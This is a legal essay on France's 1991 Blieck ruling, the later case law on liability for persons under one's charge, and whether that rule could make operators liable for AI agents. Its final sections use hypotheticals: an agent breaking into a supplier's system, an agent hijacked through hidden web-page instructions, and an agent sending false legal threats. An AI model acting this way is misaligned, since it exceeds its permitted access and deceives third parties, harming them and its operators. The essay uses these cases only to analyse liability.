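# The Blieck ruling of 1991: French liability for others as a model for liability for AI agents

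## What the court decided in 1991

In the Blieck ruling of 29 March 1991, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held an association liable for a forest fire. A man with a mental disability who lived in the association's centre had started the fire. The court held the association liable because it had charge of the way he lived, and mentioned no fault on its part. Until then, French civil courts had generally held people liable for someone else's acts only if they belonged to one of a few groups named in the Civil Code, such as parents and employers.

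A similar question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Someone still sets up the system and decides what it may do. Whether the 1991 rule can serve as a model for AI agents depends on what the court decided, and the judges wrote very little.

### Civil liability and the court

Civil liability is the duty to compensate another person for harm. In French law it is normally based on fault. Under article 1382 of the Civil Code (article 1240 since 2016), anyone who causes harm through his own fault must compensate the victim, who has to prove the fault. Liability is strict when the victim does not have to prove fault and the defendant cannot avoid liability by proving that he was not at fault. The defendant can still avoid strict liability in a few ways, such as by proving force majeure,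 an event that nobody could have resisted. Liability for others makes one person compensate the victim for harm caused by another person's act.

The Cour de cassation takes the facts as the lower judges found them and checks only whether their decision conforms to the law, according to a guide by J.-F. Weber, an honorary judge of the court, reproduced in the Universität des Saarlandes' *Comprendre un arrêt des hautes juridictions françaises* (2019). If the court approves the lower judges' reasoning, it rejects the appeal; otherwise it quashes the decision. Weber adds two points that matter for Blieck: the court lays down the law without explaining why it prefers one interpretation to another, and when it rejects an appeal, this does not necessarily mean that it fully approves of the judgment below, since it examines only the arguments put to it.

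The full court (assemblée plénière) brings together judges from all the chambers of the Cour de cassation. Cases go there when they raise a question of principle, as did two that Jourdain discusses in *Force majeure* (2006). According to the case note *Ass. Plén., 29 mars 1991, Blieck*, First President Pierre Drai convened the full court for this appeal because the question was new and one of principle. The note is short and mistakenly identifies Blieck as the disabled resident. The ruling is very terse, but in its report on 2022 the Cour de cassation ranks full-court rulings as those with the greatest doctrinal weight.

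### One sentence, two readings

The provision at issue is the first paragraph of what is now article 1242 of the Civil Code, and was article 1384 until 2016. It makes people liable for damage from their own acts and also, in the translation given in *Background Notes on the Blieck Case*, for damage "caused by the act of persons for whom one is responsible", or by things "that one has under one's guard". In 1991 the paragraphs after it named the following people:

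- parents, for their minor children living with them;
- employers, for what their employees do in the functions for which they employ them;
- teachers and craftsmen, for pupils and apprentices during the time they supervise them. For teachers in state schools, the *Loi du 5 avril 1937* (1937) had put the State in the teacher's place.

An association that houses disabled adults is not on the list. The first paragraph either only introduces the listed cases, which makes the list complete, or is a rule of its own, which makes the listed cases examples.

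The drafting history favours the first reading. Cuvelier, de Callataÿ and Delforge (2021), in *L’absence de principe général de responsabilité du fait d’autrui en matière aquilienne*, studied the debates of 1804 and found that the drafters had spent little effort on the subject, with five articles out of 2,281 dealing with liability outside contract. Treilhard, who presented the text to the legislature, stressed that liability for others had to stay within strict limits. Cuvelier et al. read the first paragraph as transitional wording between liability for one's own acts and the exceptions.

 

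The people on the list all had authority over the person who did the harm. Parents, teachers and craftsmen could escape liability by proving that they had been unable to prevent the act, but employers could not. Bertrand de Greuille told the Tribunat, one of the assemblies that examined the Code, that this was fair because the harm came out of a service from which the employer profited.

That history might have settled the matter, but from 1896 the courts had treated the other half of the same sentence, about things, as a rule of its own, which the drafters had plainly not intended either. The jurist René Demogue wrote in 1925 that a court bold enough could treat the half about people the same way. In 1933 another jurist, René Savatier, found it "extremely curious" that judges used only one of two twin provisions. He later changed his mind because he thought the 1937 law on teachers ruled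 out a broad reading (Wilmotte 2016).

The Cour de cassation was unwilling to recognise a general liability for others. In 1934 it refused to hold an uncle liable under the article for the nephew in his custody. In 1976 it quashed a judgment against a child welfare service whose ward had run away at night, taken a car and crashed it. Most scholars agreed with the court. Henri and Léon Mazeaud and André Tunc argued that industrial accidents had forced the courts to recognise a general liability for things, and that there was no comparable pressure to do so for persons. They also argued that a judge can tell which things are "under one's guard", whereas "persons for whom one is responsible" is circular unless the list specifies those persons. And since the listed cases followed different rules of proof, nobody could tell which rules a general liability would follow.

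The point about circularity seems to me the hardest to answer.

The Belgian jurist Robert Kruithof replied in the late 1970s that courts could identify the persons through the notion of custody, understood for example as a duty to supervise. The children's court at Dijon had taken a different approach in 1965. It observed that the paragraphs on parents, employers and teachers are not worded as a list, and asked why the Code should give only examples of things but a complete list of persons. A higher court overturned the decision.

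### Open institutions and the administrative courts

In France, separate courts headed by the Conseil d'État hear claims against public bodies, and the law there had changed much earlier. In the Thouzellier case of 3 February 1956, two boys from a public reform institution at Aniane had slipped away from their educator on a group walk and burgled a villa in a nearby village. The management had alerted the police and prosecutors at once, and the Conseil d'État found no fault. It still held the State liable because of the way the service worked. Legislation from 1945 on had replaced locking young offenders up with a freer system of supervised boarding, which created a "special risk" for the neighbours, who had lost the protection of the old discipline.

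The Conseil d'État later applied this no-fault liability to harm caused by psychiatric patients on trial leave and prisoners on temporary release. The court also extended it to private establishments that used the same methods with young offenders (Devys 2005, *Vers une responsabilité de plein droit*). But someone harmed by a disabled adult from a private home had to sue in the civil courts and prove fault.

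### The fire at Sornac

A resident of a sheltered-work centre at Sornac, in the Limousin, set fire to the Blieck family's forest. The family sued both the association that managed the centre and the association's insurers.

The court at Tulle found for them on the ordinary ground of fault, because the association had supervised the resident badly. On 23 March 1989 the court of appeal at Limoges upheld the result for a different reason. The centre's treatment relied on freedom, which the judges considered "incompatible with constant supervision", so the lack of supervision could not count as a fault. Instead they held that open methods create a "social risk", that the centre had to bear it, and that article 1242(1) contained a general presumption of liability for persons one must answer for. This is close to applying the Thouzellier approach under the Civil Code.

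The association and its insurers appealed, arguing that a person is liable for the acts of another only in the cases the law specifies, and that the Limoges judges had not stated on what basis the association was liable for the acts of those in its care.

Advocate general Dontenwille, the law officer advising the court, recommended that it reject the appeal. Cuvelier and colleagues sum up his case in four arguments. One was that the drafters had meant the list as examples. In support, he cited the eighteenth-century jurist Pothier, who extended what he wrote about fathers to tutors and everyone else with children in their charge. This argument is the weakest of the four because it conflicts with Treilhard's speech and because Pothier's remark concerns children, while the Sornac resident was an adult.

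Dontenwille's argument from social change is stronger, because it answers the Mazeauds and Tunc on their own terms. He argued that machines had created a new risk in the nineteenth century, and the courts had adapted the law of liability for things to it. In the late twentieth century society had stopped shutting mentally disabled people away, and this too created a special risk, which he thought the institutions in charge should bear. He added that the court should treat liability for persons consistently with liability for things, and that a victim's rights should not depend on whether the institution was public or private. According to Wilmotte, he closed by appealing to solidarity with the victims of liberal methods of treatment, to be funded through insurance premiums.

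### The reasoning of the full court

The full court rejected the appeal. Its decision, the Cour de cassation's *Association des centres éducatifs v. Blieck* (1991), is four short paragraphs long in Tony Weir's English translation, and the reasoning is a single sentence. The Limoges judges had found that the centre existed to receive mentally disabled people in a protected environment, and that this resident's regime left him completely free to move about by day. From these findings, the court concluded that the association had accepted the charge of permanently organising and controlling his way of life. The association therefore had to answer for him under article 1242(1) and pay for the damage.

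Each part of the formula limits the rule. The association had *accepted* the charge, a word missing from Weir's version, which has "had taken longterm control" instead. It organised and controlled a way of life, which is much broader than any particular act. It also did so permanently, so the rule would presumably not cover a neighbour who looks after someone for an afternoon.

The court counted the resident's freedom to walk where he liked all day among the facts showing that the association had charge of him, although that freedom might seem to show a lack of control. The judges did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the association ran an open form of treatment, and letting residents go out alone was one of the ways it organised their lives. Control in this sense does not require that anyone could have stopped the man from lighting the fire. If residents' freedom counted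 against liability, an institution would be liable for less the more freedom it gave, while its neighbours ran a greater risk.

The Cour de cassation did not repeat the Limoges judges' theory of social risk, and by Weber's account of what a rejection means, it did not have to endorse that theory. It also did not call the liability strict or list any defences; the criminal chamber settled that only in 1997. Lemaire (2005), in *Rupture ou continuité dans la responsabilité des organismes publics envers les tiers*, describes Blieck as a transposition of Thouzellier. That description fits the outcome better than the wording, because the Conseil d'État had started from the danger that a method creates for the neighbours, while the Cour de cassation started from who had taken charge of a person's life.

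### A general principle or one more case

Commentators immediately disagreed about how far the ruling went. Geneviève Viney and Patrice Jourdain both welcomed it but read it narrowly, though Viney wrote that it left a door ajar. The court had referred only to the facts before it and had stated no general rule, so on their reading it had only added institutions that take charge of disabled people's way of life to the list of those liable for others.

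Jacques Ghestin saw Blieck as the first application of a general principle. So did Christian Larroumet, although he had objected in 1977 that liability is "essentially individual". The Belgian scholar Ingrid Moreau-Margrève argued that, because the association was not on any list, the court could hold it liable only by treating the first paragraph as a rule in its own right. Since that paragraph is written in general terms, she reasoned, it cannot cover just one set of facts.

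Her argument shows that the list was no longer complete, but not who else belongs on it, because the paragraph is circular, as the Mazeauds and Tunc had complained. The only criterion available in 1991 was the one the court had drawn from the facts at Sornac. A court could apply that criterion widely or narrowly without contradicting the ruling, and later judges did both.

The ruling seemed likely to close a gap in the liability rules for families, which Hauser (1991) described within months in *Autorité parentale*. When a child went to live with a third party, the parents stopped being liable because the child no longer lived with them. The third party was not on the list of people liable for others, so the victim had to prove that someone was personally at fault. Hauser thought the new rule should cover institutions that take in minors, and perhaps a third party to whom a judge entrusts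 a child after a divorce. He doubted that it covered a parent without parental authority whom the child merely visits, because such a parent does not organise the child's life permanently. He advised anyone who took in minors or protected adults to review their insurance.

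## When a supervisor answers for another person's acts

Hauser's expectation about institutions that take in minors came true within a few years. A French children's judge can remove a child in danger from the parents and place him with a relative, a home or a welfare service, and most of the later cases concern such children. The judge Michel Huyette (2003), in *La responsabilité civile des services éducatifs privés qui accueillent des mineurs délinquants*, cites a ruling of October 1996 that made these services strictly liable. The courts also added the word "directing" to the 1991 formula. The party liable for another's acts, called the supervisor here, has the permanent charge of organising, directing and controlling the way of life of someone else, the supervised person.

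### Where the charge comes from

In 1991 the court referred to a charge that the association had "accepted", without mentioning a judge's order. Later courts have mostly looked for an official decision. On 7 May 2003 the Cour de cassation ruled on a road accident that had injured a passenger. The driver was a minor whom a children's judge had placed in a home. The court held that the association running the home had been given charge of his way of life and still had it, so it was liable to the passenger. Huyette approved of treating young offenders like other children in care, since they live in the same homes under the same staff. He also admitted that their victims had needed the change least, because they could already sue the State without proving fault.

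The Conseil d'État adopted the same test for public bodies on 11 February 2005. A boy in a State institution had set fire to a hostel during a Sunday outing, and the administrative appeal court had found no fault because the staff had no reason to expect arson. The Conseil d'État held that a children's judge who entrusts a minor to someone transfers responsibility for organising, directing and controlling the minor's life. The State was therefore liable without fault. Bon (2005) points out in *Vers une responsabilité de plein droit du fait des personnes* that the reasoning closely follows that of the Cour de cassation but does not refer to what is now article 1242(1).

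A family arrangement does not transfer the charge of a child, however long it lasts. The file of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1045 QPC* (2023) includes an example from February 2005, in which a thirteen-year-old boy had started a fire. He had lived with his grandmother and her partner, later her husband, since he was one, and a children's judge had seen no need for a custody order because the parents agreed to the arrangement. The court of appeal at Colmar concluded from these facts that the couple had organised and controlled the boy's way of life, and ordered them to pay €118,853. The criminal chamber of the Cour de cassation, which also hears victims' claims for compensation, quashed the judgment. The parents had entrusted the boy to his grandmother themselves, so in law he still lived with them and they remained liable.

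That grandmother fit the words of the 1991 test about as well as anyone could, but she still did not have to pay. On 28 June 2024 the full court ruled more generally that parents who share parental authority stop being liable only when an administrative or judicial decision entrusts the child to a third party. Brena and Dercourt reproduce the ruling for their students in *La responsabilité des parents du fait de leur enfant mineur*. Hauser had hoped that the Blieck rule would protect victims by making the third party liable, but for informal arrangements the courts have protected them by keeping the parents liable.

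Contracts raise more difficulty. *Cour de cassation, 15 décembre 2011, n°10-25740* (2011), published by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), concerns a retirement home where a resident with Alzheimer's disease struck another during the night and killed him. The attacker's insurer argued that a home which takes in such patients and lets them move about freely has accepted permanent charge of their way of life, which is very nearly the reasoning of the 1991 ruling. The court replied in one sentence that the home was not liable for the attacker under article 1242(1) because he lived there under a contract.

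Develay (2012), in *Responsabilité d'un club sportif et d'une maison de retraite*, accepts the court's result but not its reasoning. The victim also had a contract with the home, and French law does not let one party to a contract sue the other under the general liability rules for harm that the contract covers. Develay thinks this was enough to decide the case and that the attacker's contract was irrelevant. The disagreement matters for people who have no contract with the home. For example, a passer-by attacked by a resident in the street could still rely on article 1242(1) under Develay's reasoning, but not under the court's.

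The court did not explain why a contract should make the difference. The reason may be that a resident who signs one keeps legal control of his life and can leave, though nothing in the 1991 ruling indicates that the man at Sornac had less control over his. Nor does agreement in itself prevent a transfer of the charge. In 2016 the Conseil d'État considered a minor whom a local authority had taken into care with his parents' consent, under written placement contracts. It held that the authority's decision to do so can transfer the charge if its care is lasting and comprehensive. The difference is that no public decision gave the retirement home charge of its resident.

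Being appointed guardian by a court may not be enough to make someone liable for another person's acts. A court can appoint a guardian for an adult whose mental faculties have deteriorated, and the appointment covers the protection of the person as well as his property. But according to a case note from CNAPE, a federation of child protection associations, the Cour de cassation held on 25 February 1998 that this status alone does not make the guardian liable for the adult's acts. By contrast, Bon reports that by 2005 the court had extended strict liability to guardians of minors, reasoning that they have permanent charge of the child's way of life. A criminal chamber ruling of 28 March 2000 supports the same view. The positions on adults and minors are compatible if guarding an adult's interests is a narrower task than bringing up a child, though that explanation would be harder to apply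 to a guardian who in fact ran every detail of an adult's life.

### Permanence without presence

A child in care may cause harm while spending a weekend with his parents, when the institution is not there to supervise him. The courts hesitated over who should pay in such cases. In a ruling of 6 June 2002, which Huyette cites, the Cour de cassation held the institution liable. Its liability ends only when its mission is suspended or interrupted, and an occasional visit home does not suspend or interrupt it. Bon adds that the institution also stays liable while the minor is on a work placement, unless a judge has ended or paused its mission.

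The Conseil d'État went equally far in its 2016 case. The boy had spent his weekdays at a training centre and his weekends with his father, and committed his offences near his father's house. The appeal court at Nancy thought this enough to clear the local authority. The Conseil d'État disagreed, saying the judges should have asked who had legal charge of the boy's life during that period, regardless of where he was staying on the day. It added that this legal charge does not end even if a child goes home on his own initiative.

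In the reverse case, the Cour de cassation's *Civ. 2ème 19 juin 2008* (2008), a children's judge had given an association a year-long mission to help and advise a family and to follow the child's development. For part of July the same judge placed the boy with a couple, and he set fire to the building where they lived. The couple's insurer sued the association and its insurer and lost, because the mission to advise gave the association no effective power to direct or watch over the boy, or to control his way of life. An official mandate therefore makes a supervisor liable only if it hands over the running of the person's life.

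"Permanent" seems to mean that the supervisor's responsibility continues at night, on outings and at weekends until someone with authority ends it. It has little to do with how long the arrangement lasts. Twelve years with a grandmother did not count, while a placement for a limited period can. In October 2002, in a case against the mother of one of the campers, the criminal chamber held that a holiday organiser does not acquire the charge by taking a child for three weeks to a camp 1,000 kilometres from home.

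### Sports clubs

In two rulings of 22 May 1995, the Cour de cassation applied article 1242(1) to sports clubs. A club organises, directs and controls its members' activity during a match or training session, but not their way of life. Develay therefore divides the case law since Blieck into two branches, one for institutions in charge of a person's way of life and one for clubs in charge of their members' sport.

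The extension came with a condition that victims must prove. In *Assemblée plénière 29 juin 2007* (2007), the full Cour de cassation quashed a judgment about a rugby match and held that a club is liable only if one or more of its members committed a fault consisting of a breach of the rules of the game. The victim need not identify which member broke the rules, which helps when a crowd of players goes down together. The Cour de cassation (2018) repeated the formula word for word under the article's new number, in a case involving a referee.

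The sports cases do not show that any partial control brings liability. Players in contact sports get injured even when everyone plays correctly, and strict liability for every such injury would make the clubs insurers of the game. The courts avoided this by holding clubs liable only when a player broke the rules of play, and everyday life has no comparable rulebook.

### What the supervised person must have done

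The rule for parents is clear and severe. In the summer of 1975 a seven-year-old shot an arrow from a home-made bow at a friend, who lost an eye. The boy's father argued that the judges should have asked whether so young a child could understand what he was doing. On 9 May 1984 the full court held that it was enough that the child's act had directly caused the harm. On 13 December 2002 it went further and said explicitly that the act need not be wrongful. One of the two cases decided that day arose from an improvised ball game, in which a tackle brought one boy down on top of another. The court of appeal had found no fault in either boy and dismissed the claim, but the full court quashed its judgment.

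*Jurisprudence. Ass. Plén., 13 décembre 2002*, a short commentary on the jurist Marie-Anne Frison-Roche's site, mafr.fr, explains the attraction of the rule. In another 1984 case, a child had injured a playmate with a stick, and French law already made whoever has custody of a stick liable without fault. To the injured child, it makes no difference whether a stick or a falling body hits him. The commentary also reports legal scholars' worry that if a child's innocent movement makes his parents liable just as a moving vehicle makes its driver liable, the law is treating the child like a car. This objection is about dignity and does not show that any victim receives too much. It is right, though, that liability for a person's act looks much like liability for a thing once neither requires fault.

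It remains open whether supervisors of the Blieck kind are liable only when the supervised person's act is wrongful. The Cour de cassation has applied the test of "any direct cause" to parents and "breach of the rules" to clubs, but neither test was written for an institution in charge of someone's life. The courts have not had to decide the question in the cases so far, because arson and delinquency are wrongful on any view. Wilmotte (2016), in *Une généralisation de la responsabilité du fait d'autrui*, treats the need for a wrongful act as a separate question and finds the French case law after 1991 inconsistent in general.

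There are reasonable arguments both ways. An institution that takes over a child steps into the parents' place, and a victim should not lose his claim because the boy who fell on him was in care. On the other hand, the 2002 rulings rest on the rules for parents, whereas institutions, like clubs, fall under the first paragraph, and the only formula the full court has given there requires a fault. For children, the first argument looks stronger. It carries less weight for disabled adults, because they have no parents legally answerable for them and so there is no equal treatment to preserve.

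In practice the gap is narrower than it sounds, because someone who cannot understand his actions can still be at fault. French courts used to hold that fault requires the ability to tell right from wrong, which protected small children from liability. According to mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Ass. Plén., 9 mai 1984*, the full court abolished that principle in the rulings of that day. Judges compare what the child did with what a careful person would have done and disregard what the child understood. Mental illness does not excuse an adult from paying compensation either. In the retirement home case, the heirs of the man with Alzheimer's had to compensate the victim's family. So even if victims must prove a wrongful act by the supervised person, they do not have to prove a guilty mind.

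### Defences and insurance

The criminal chamber of the Cour de cassation decided on 26 March 1997 that an institution cannot escape liability for the minors in its care by proving that it was not at fault. A 2004 note to the English translation of the Blieck ruling compares this liability to the liability of a custodian for a thing. It lists three events that can excuse the supervisor: force majeure, the victim's own fault and the act of a third party.

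The third item is doubtful. The Conseil d'État accepts only force majeure and the victim's fault as defences against the victim, and Bon reads this as excluding acts of third parties. A public supervisor must pay the victim first and can then seek a contribution from the third party. The Cour de cassation's formula for parents varies. One ruling of 13 December 2002 refers to an "external cause" and a companion ruling of the same day to "force majeure". The difference probably matters little if a third party's act must be unforeseeable and irresistible to excuse anyone completely.

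Force majeure is a narrow defence. In the holiday camp case, the mother argued that she could have done nothing from 1,000 kilometres away. The judges answered that the event must be unforeseeable, irresistible and external, and that she had chosen to send her son there. Develay suggests that the killing in the retirement home might have qualified, because the attacker had shown no aggression since his arrival and the home's scheduled rounds could not have prevented the attack. This is a plausible reading of those facts, but extending it to Blieck cases would undo the rule. An unexpected outburst by the supervised person is exactly the risk for which the supervisor answers, and is hard to call external to the supervisor.

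A victim's fault usually reduces compensation without cancelling it. In 2011 the Cour de cassation heard the claim of a cyclist who had collided at speed with a ten-year-old on roller skates. The court of appeal had cleared the boy's father of all liability because the cyclist was careless. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision because the cyclist's conduct had not been unforeseeable and irresistible for the father. The full court went further in victims' favour on 29 May 2026, in a contractual case described in *Revirement de jurisprudence sur l'effet exonératoire de l'imprudence de la victime* (2026). Under that ruling, a professional organiser of leisure activities who failed to give the necessary safety instructions can no longer rely on a participant's mere carelessness to reduce compensation for bodily injury. The ruling covers only contractual liability, so it does not take the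 defence away from supervisors under article 1242(1).

Strict liability on this scale depends on insurance. Huyette observes that the services, backed by their insurers, pay far more compensation than before. The mafr.fr commentary says the full court could protect victims without really harming parents because the parents were insured. Much of the case law on who controls another person's life consists of disputes between two insurers over a loss that one of them has already covered. One insurer brought the retirement home case, another sued the association that had only advised a family, and a third took the local authority to the Conseil d'État.

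The conditions for liability still matter, because a rule that shifts losses to whoever can insure them works badly if nobody can tell in advance who should buy the insurance. The 2004 note suggests that the Cour de cassation softened the rule in several cases where it would have made volunteers liable, who often have no insurance for this risk. Families and homes were also unsure. In *Question écrite n° 90874*, the deputy Rudy Salles complained to the education minister of a "legal vagueness" over minors in care, since either the parents' policy or the institution's might cover the harm they do.

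### Attempts to put the rule into statute

The French Ministry of Justice published a draft reform of civil liability in March 2017. It would have made people liable for others only in the cases it listed, so courts could no longer have used the first paragraph to create new ones. Institutions with permanent charge of a minor's or an adult's way of life under a judicial or administrative decision would have stayed strictly liable. Professionals who supervise others under a contract would also have been liable, unless they proved that they were not at fault. The draft also settled the question that the courts have left open, by requiring that the supervised person's act be one that would make him liable himself. Senate bill 678 of July 2020 kept the main features of this scheme. In both texts, the supervised person is a human being, either a minor or an adult.

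Neither text appears to have become law by late 2026, but the courts are carrying out parts of the reform themselves through case law. When the full court changed the rule for separated parents in 2024, it had to reinterpret the words "living with them" in article 1242. Its 2026 ruling on careless victims came close to what the 2017 draft had proposed for bodily injury.

Belgium extended liability for others through legislation instead of case law. Its Civil Code contained nearly the same article as the French one, but on 19 June 1997 the Belgian Court of Cassation refused to find a general liability for others in it. According to Cuvelier and colleagues, the court considered that only the legislature could add new cases. The legislature has now done so in Book 6 of the new Belgian Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025. Article 6.13 covers anyone who has the general and continuous task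 of organising and supervising other people's way of life.

The Belgian rule is broader than the French one in one respect, because the supervisor's task may come from a contract as well as from a statute or an official decision. It excludes sports clubs, babysitters, grandparents and the guardians of protected adults, whose supervision is too brief or too partial. The supervised person must have committed a fault or some other act that gives rise to liability, and must have done so while under supervision. The supervisor avoids liability by proving that the harm was not due to a fault in his supervision. Article 6.13 would probably have applied to the retirement home in the 2011 case and allowed it to raise this defence. The main dispute would probably have been over the night rounds, since staff made only three of the five in the protocol.

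## Can an AI agent stand in the place of the supervised person?

In every case and reform text so far, the supervised person is a human being. An AI agent resembles the man at Sornac in one way that mattered in 1991, because someone else sets the terms on which it operates and then lets it choose its own steps. French writers on robots have mostly ignored this resemblance or mentioned it only briefly.

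### What French writers have made of the comparison

Pouget (2019), in *La réparation du dommage impliquant une intelligence artificielle*, a doctoral thesis on compensation for harm involving AI, cites the Blieck ruling but reverses the roles, asking whether an AI system could be liable for a human whose way of life it organised. He rejects the idea on ethical grounds. Elsewhere he comes closer to putting the AI agent in the supervised person's place. He argues that the people in charge of an agent impaired by damage, wear or obsolescence must deactivate it, and bear the consequences if they do not. He likens them to a public body that is liable for a disabled person who is also personally liable.

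That comparison is only one sentence long, and it is more limited than it appears. In Pouget's version, the people in charge pay because they failed to switch something off, which is close to ordinary fault, whereas the association at Sornac paid without being at fault. He also assumes that the agent already has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties.

*Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a chapter in Éditions ENI's practical guide to deploying AI, considers liability for others directly but does not name Blieck. It cites the courts' formula about organising, directing and controlling another's way of life or activity, and raises two difficulties. The AI system would have to count as another person, and its opacity makes it hard to tell who really has power over it.

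### The argument step by step

None of these passages argues from the 1991 ruling to AI agents in full. A reconstruction of the argument needs five premises:

1. Article 1242(1) is open to cases that the Code does not list.
2. A lasting power to organise, direct and control is what brings a case under it.
3. Whoever runs an AI agent has that power through the agent's goals, permissions and tools and the ability to shut it down, even though the agent makes its own daily choices.
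4. An AI agent can count as one of the "persons" for whom someone must answer.
5. An agent's conduct can be the kind of act that makes a supervisor liable.

If all five hold, whoever runs an agent must pay for the harm it causes, however careful he was.

The first premise is fairly safe. The courts added sports clubs to the list of those liable for others in 1995, and the drafts that would have closed the list have not become law. But the courts have extended only the list of who is liable, and they have never had to decide whether this liability can cover the acts of something that is not human.

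The second premise simplifies the case law. The grandmother in the 2005 case had that power in fact, but no official decision had given it to her. No authority entrusts an AI agent to a company either. A defender of the argument could reply that the official decision matters in those cases because it settles whether the parents or someone else must pay, and that this question doesn't arise for an agent, which has no parents.

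The retirement home case is harder to apply to AI agents, because the court treated a contract as a reason against liability and companies usually obtain their agents by contract. However, the home's contract was with the resident, who could end it and leave, whereas a company's contract is with its supplier, and the software cannot end it. Belgium's new rule already allows the supervisor's task to arise from a contract.

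Victims and insurers would still need a way to know who has charge of an agent. Guegan (2016), in *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique*, proposes compulsory registration for robots that operate autonomously among people. The register would show each robot's owner, abilities and financial assets. He wants it as the starting point for a new legal status, but it could equally establish who has charge of an agent, as a judge's order does for a child in care.

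### Control over an agent that chooses for itself

A company that uses an AI agent for purchasing, for example, writes the agent's instructions, connects it to the company's email and ordering system, sets a spending limit and decides which actions need a human's approval. The agent then chooses which suppliers to contact and what to write to them. The company can read the records and stop the agent at any time.

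French authors disagree about whether this is control. Audit (2024), in *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?*, gives the example of a household robot that finds its elderly owner badly dehydrated, with nothing to drink in the house. The robot goes out to buy water, finds the usual shop shut, looks up opening hours and walks to another one. Nobody programmed this plan. Audit is discussing liability for things, which requires a custodian who controls the thing. He doubts that giving a robot an order is enough, since its software carries out every step. He cites Loiseau, who finds control in the power to stop the machine, and Coulon, who replies that people buy such robots to be relieved of controlling them.

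The 1991 test largely avoids this dispute because the court did not treat the resident's freedom as a lack of control. On that reasoning, the robot that walks to the second shop is still in its owner's charge. The same reasoning answers Éditions ENI's doubt that an operator can have power over a system without having influenced its code or training, since the association at Sornac had not formed the resident's character either.

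Éditions ENI also asks what happens if a system has changed itself so much that even its creator has lost control. The children's cases suggest that a supervisor would remain responsible for an agent that escapes his control, as he does for a child in care who goes home on his own initiative.

The comparison also breaks down because power over an AI agent is usually divided, whereas nobody outside the Sornac centre could change the resident's character overnight. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally under its own authority. Either might be the supervisor, depending on how the agent is used.

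### One hour, several months and a remote update

Suppose someone uses an agent for an hour to tidy a shared online folder, and the agent deletes a stranger's photographs. The user can hardly have had charge of the agent, since the organiser of a holiday camp did not have charge of a child who stayed for three weeks. The child's mother stayed liable in that case, and her nearest equivalent here is the provider, which trained the model, limits what it will do and can withdraw it. But the provider did not choose the task and probably knew nothing about it.

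It is also unclear what "the agent" is. The user only borrowed the underlying model, but organised the entire existence of the particular copy that started with the user's request and stopped an hour later. Pouget runs into a similar problem with legal personality, which he would grant once a machine can interact autonomously outside testing and freeze whenever it is switched off. That works for a robot with one body but is much harder to apply to a model that runs in thousands of copies at once. The test of permanent charge has the same weakness, and the 1991 rule does not clearly identify a supervisor in the one-hour case.

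The purchasing agent is an easier case if the company runs it for months. The company set its goals and permissions, keeps it running at night and at weekends, and can end the arrangement. An agent run this way is as strong a candidate as any AI agent for having a supervisor in the Blieck sense.

An AI agent that does a buyer's job looks more like an employee than like a resident of a care home, and the Civil Code already makes employers liable for their employees. Pouget points out that this liability requires only effective authority, not an employment contract. It differs from Blieck liability mainly in a defence defined by a full-court ruling of 1988. An employer escapes liability only if the employee acted outside his functions, without authorisation and for purposes unconnected with his duties. A purchasing agent that breaks into a supplier's system to get a better price is still pursuing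 the company's purpose, so the defence would fail.

Pouget considers the employer model for AI systems that give orders to other AI systems. He rejects it partly because he thinks the employer's defence presupposes a mental independence that only human-like AI could have. That seems too demanding, because an outsider can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and the agent may then serve the outsider's purposes without any mental independence. An employer might then escape liability, but a supervisor under article 1242(1) probably would not, since it is doubtful whether a third party's act excuses him. The Blieck model could therefore be better than the employer model for victims of hijacked agents.

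Suppose the provider replaces the model remotely, and the next day the purchasing agent starts sending suppliers false threats of legal action, although the company's instructions have not changed. Éditions ENI suggests that whoever is responsible for a system's code, training and updates may be best placed to answer for it, even if the user has handled it clumsily. The case law on children points towards holding the company liable, as deployer, because a supervisor remains in charge until someone with authority suspends or ends that role. An update does neither, just as a doctor who changes a resident's medication does not take over the running of his life.

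The answer is less clear if the provider can also rewrite the agent's limits, block its tools or switch it off without asking the deployer. The provider then directs and controls part of what the agent does, and the French formula does not obviously cover two unrelated supervisors with different powers. For AI systems that give orders to one another, Pouget prefers liability *in solidum*, under which the victim can claim the whole sum from either party. Applying this to the provider and the deployer would protect the victim and leave the two companies to divide the damages between them. But it would no longer identify the one body in charge, which is what made the 1991 test useful.

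### Whether software can be one of the "persons"

Éditions ENI objects that liability for others (*autrui*) seems to require another legal person. The wording of article 1242(1) strengthens this objection because it separates persons from things. A court that classed software as a person under the article would have to explain why it was not a thing.

One way round the objection is to give AI systems legal personality. In February 2017 the European Parliament, acting on a report by Mady Delvaux, asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Critics sent the Commission an open letter opposing this, and the idea never became a legislative proposal. In October 2020 Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

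Audit does not think the idea absurd. The law has used legal personality as a technique for companies, certain Hindu idols and, since 2017, New Zealand's Whanganui River. But granting it also expresses respect for the recipient, and he fears that a robot with some of the legal attributes of a person would gradually gain more. He sees no present need to take that risk because existing law, though it raises difficulties, still gives victims a human or corporate defendant. Éditions ENI adds that if the AI system itself were liable, those who wrote its code or trained it might escape any sanction.

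Pouget and Guegan are more favourable, though neither would give robots the same status as humans. Pouget wants a fictional personality that exists only to serve human interests, mainly by making compensation easier. The agent could owe money but would have no rights, not even the right to defend itself against a human attacker. Guegan imagines a status between person and thing, with rights that vary according to the robot's autonomy, its contact with people and how dangerous it is.

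The objection can also be answered by analogy. In 2019 a European Commission expert group on liability for new technologies concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. It proposed instead that anyone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable on the same terms as for the helper. A patient injured by a surgical robot should not be worse off than one injured by a member of the hospital's staff. Because the proposal depends on what the machine does for its operator, it does not require a decision on the machine's legal status.

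History gives the analogy some support. Audit recalls that early Roman law treated slaves as things. Masters were still liable for wrongs their slaves committed, so liability for another's conduct does not logically require the other to be a legal person. In *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, an article on Quebec law, Vermeys (2018) quotes a modern reason to look beyond the category of things, which is that robots that decide independently of human control are hard to regard as simple tools.

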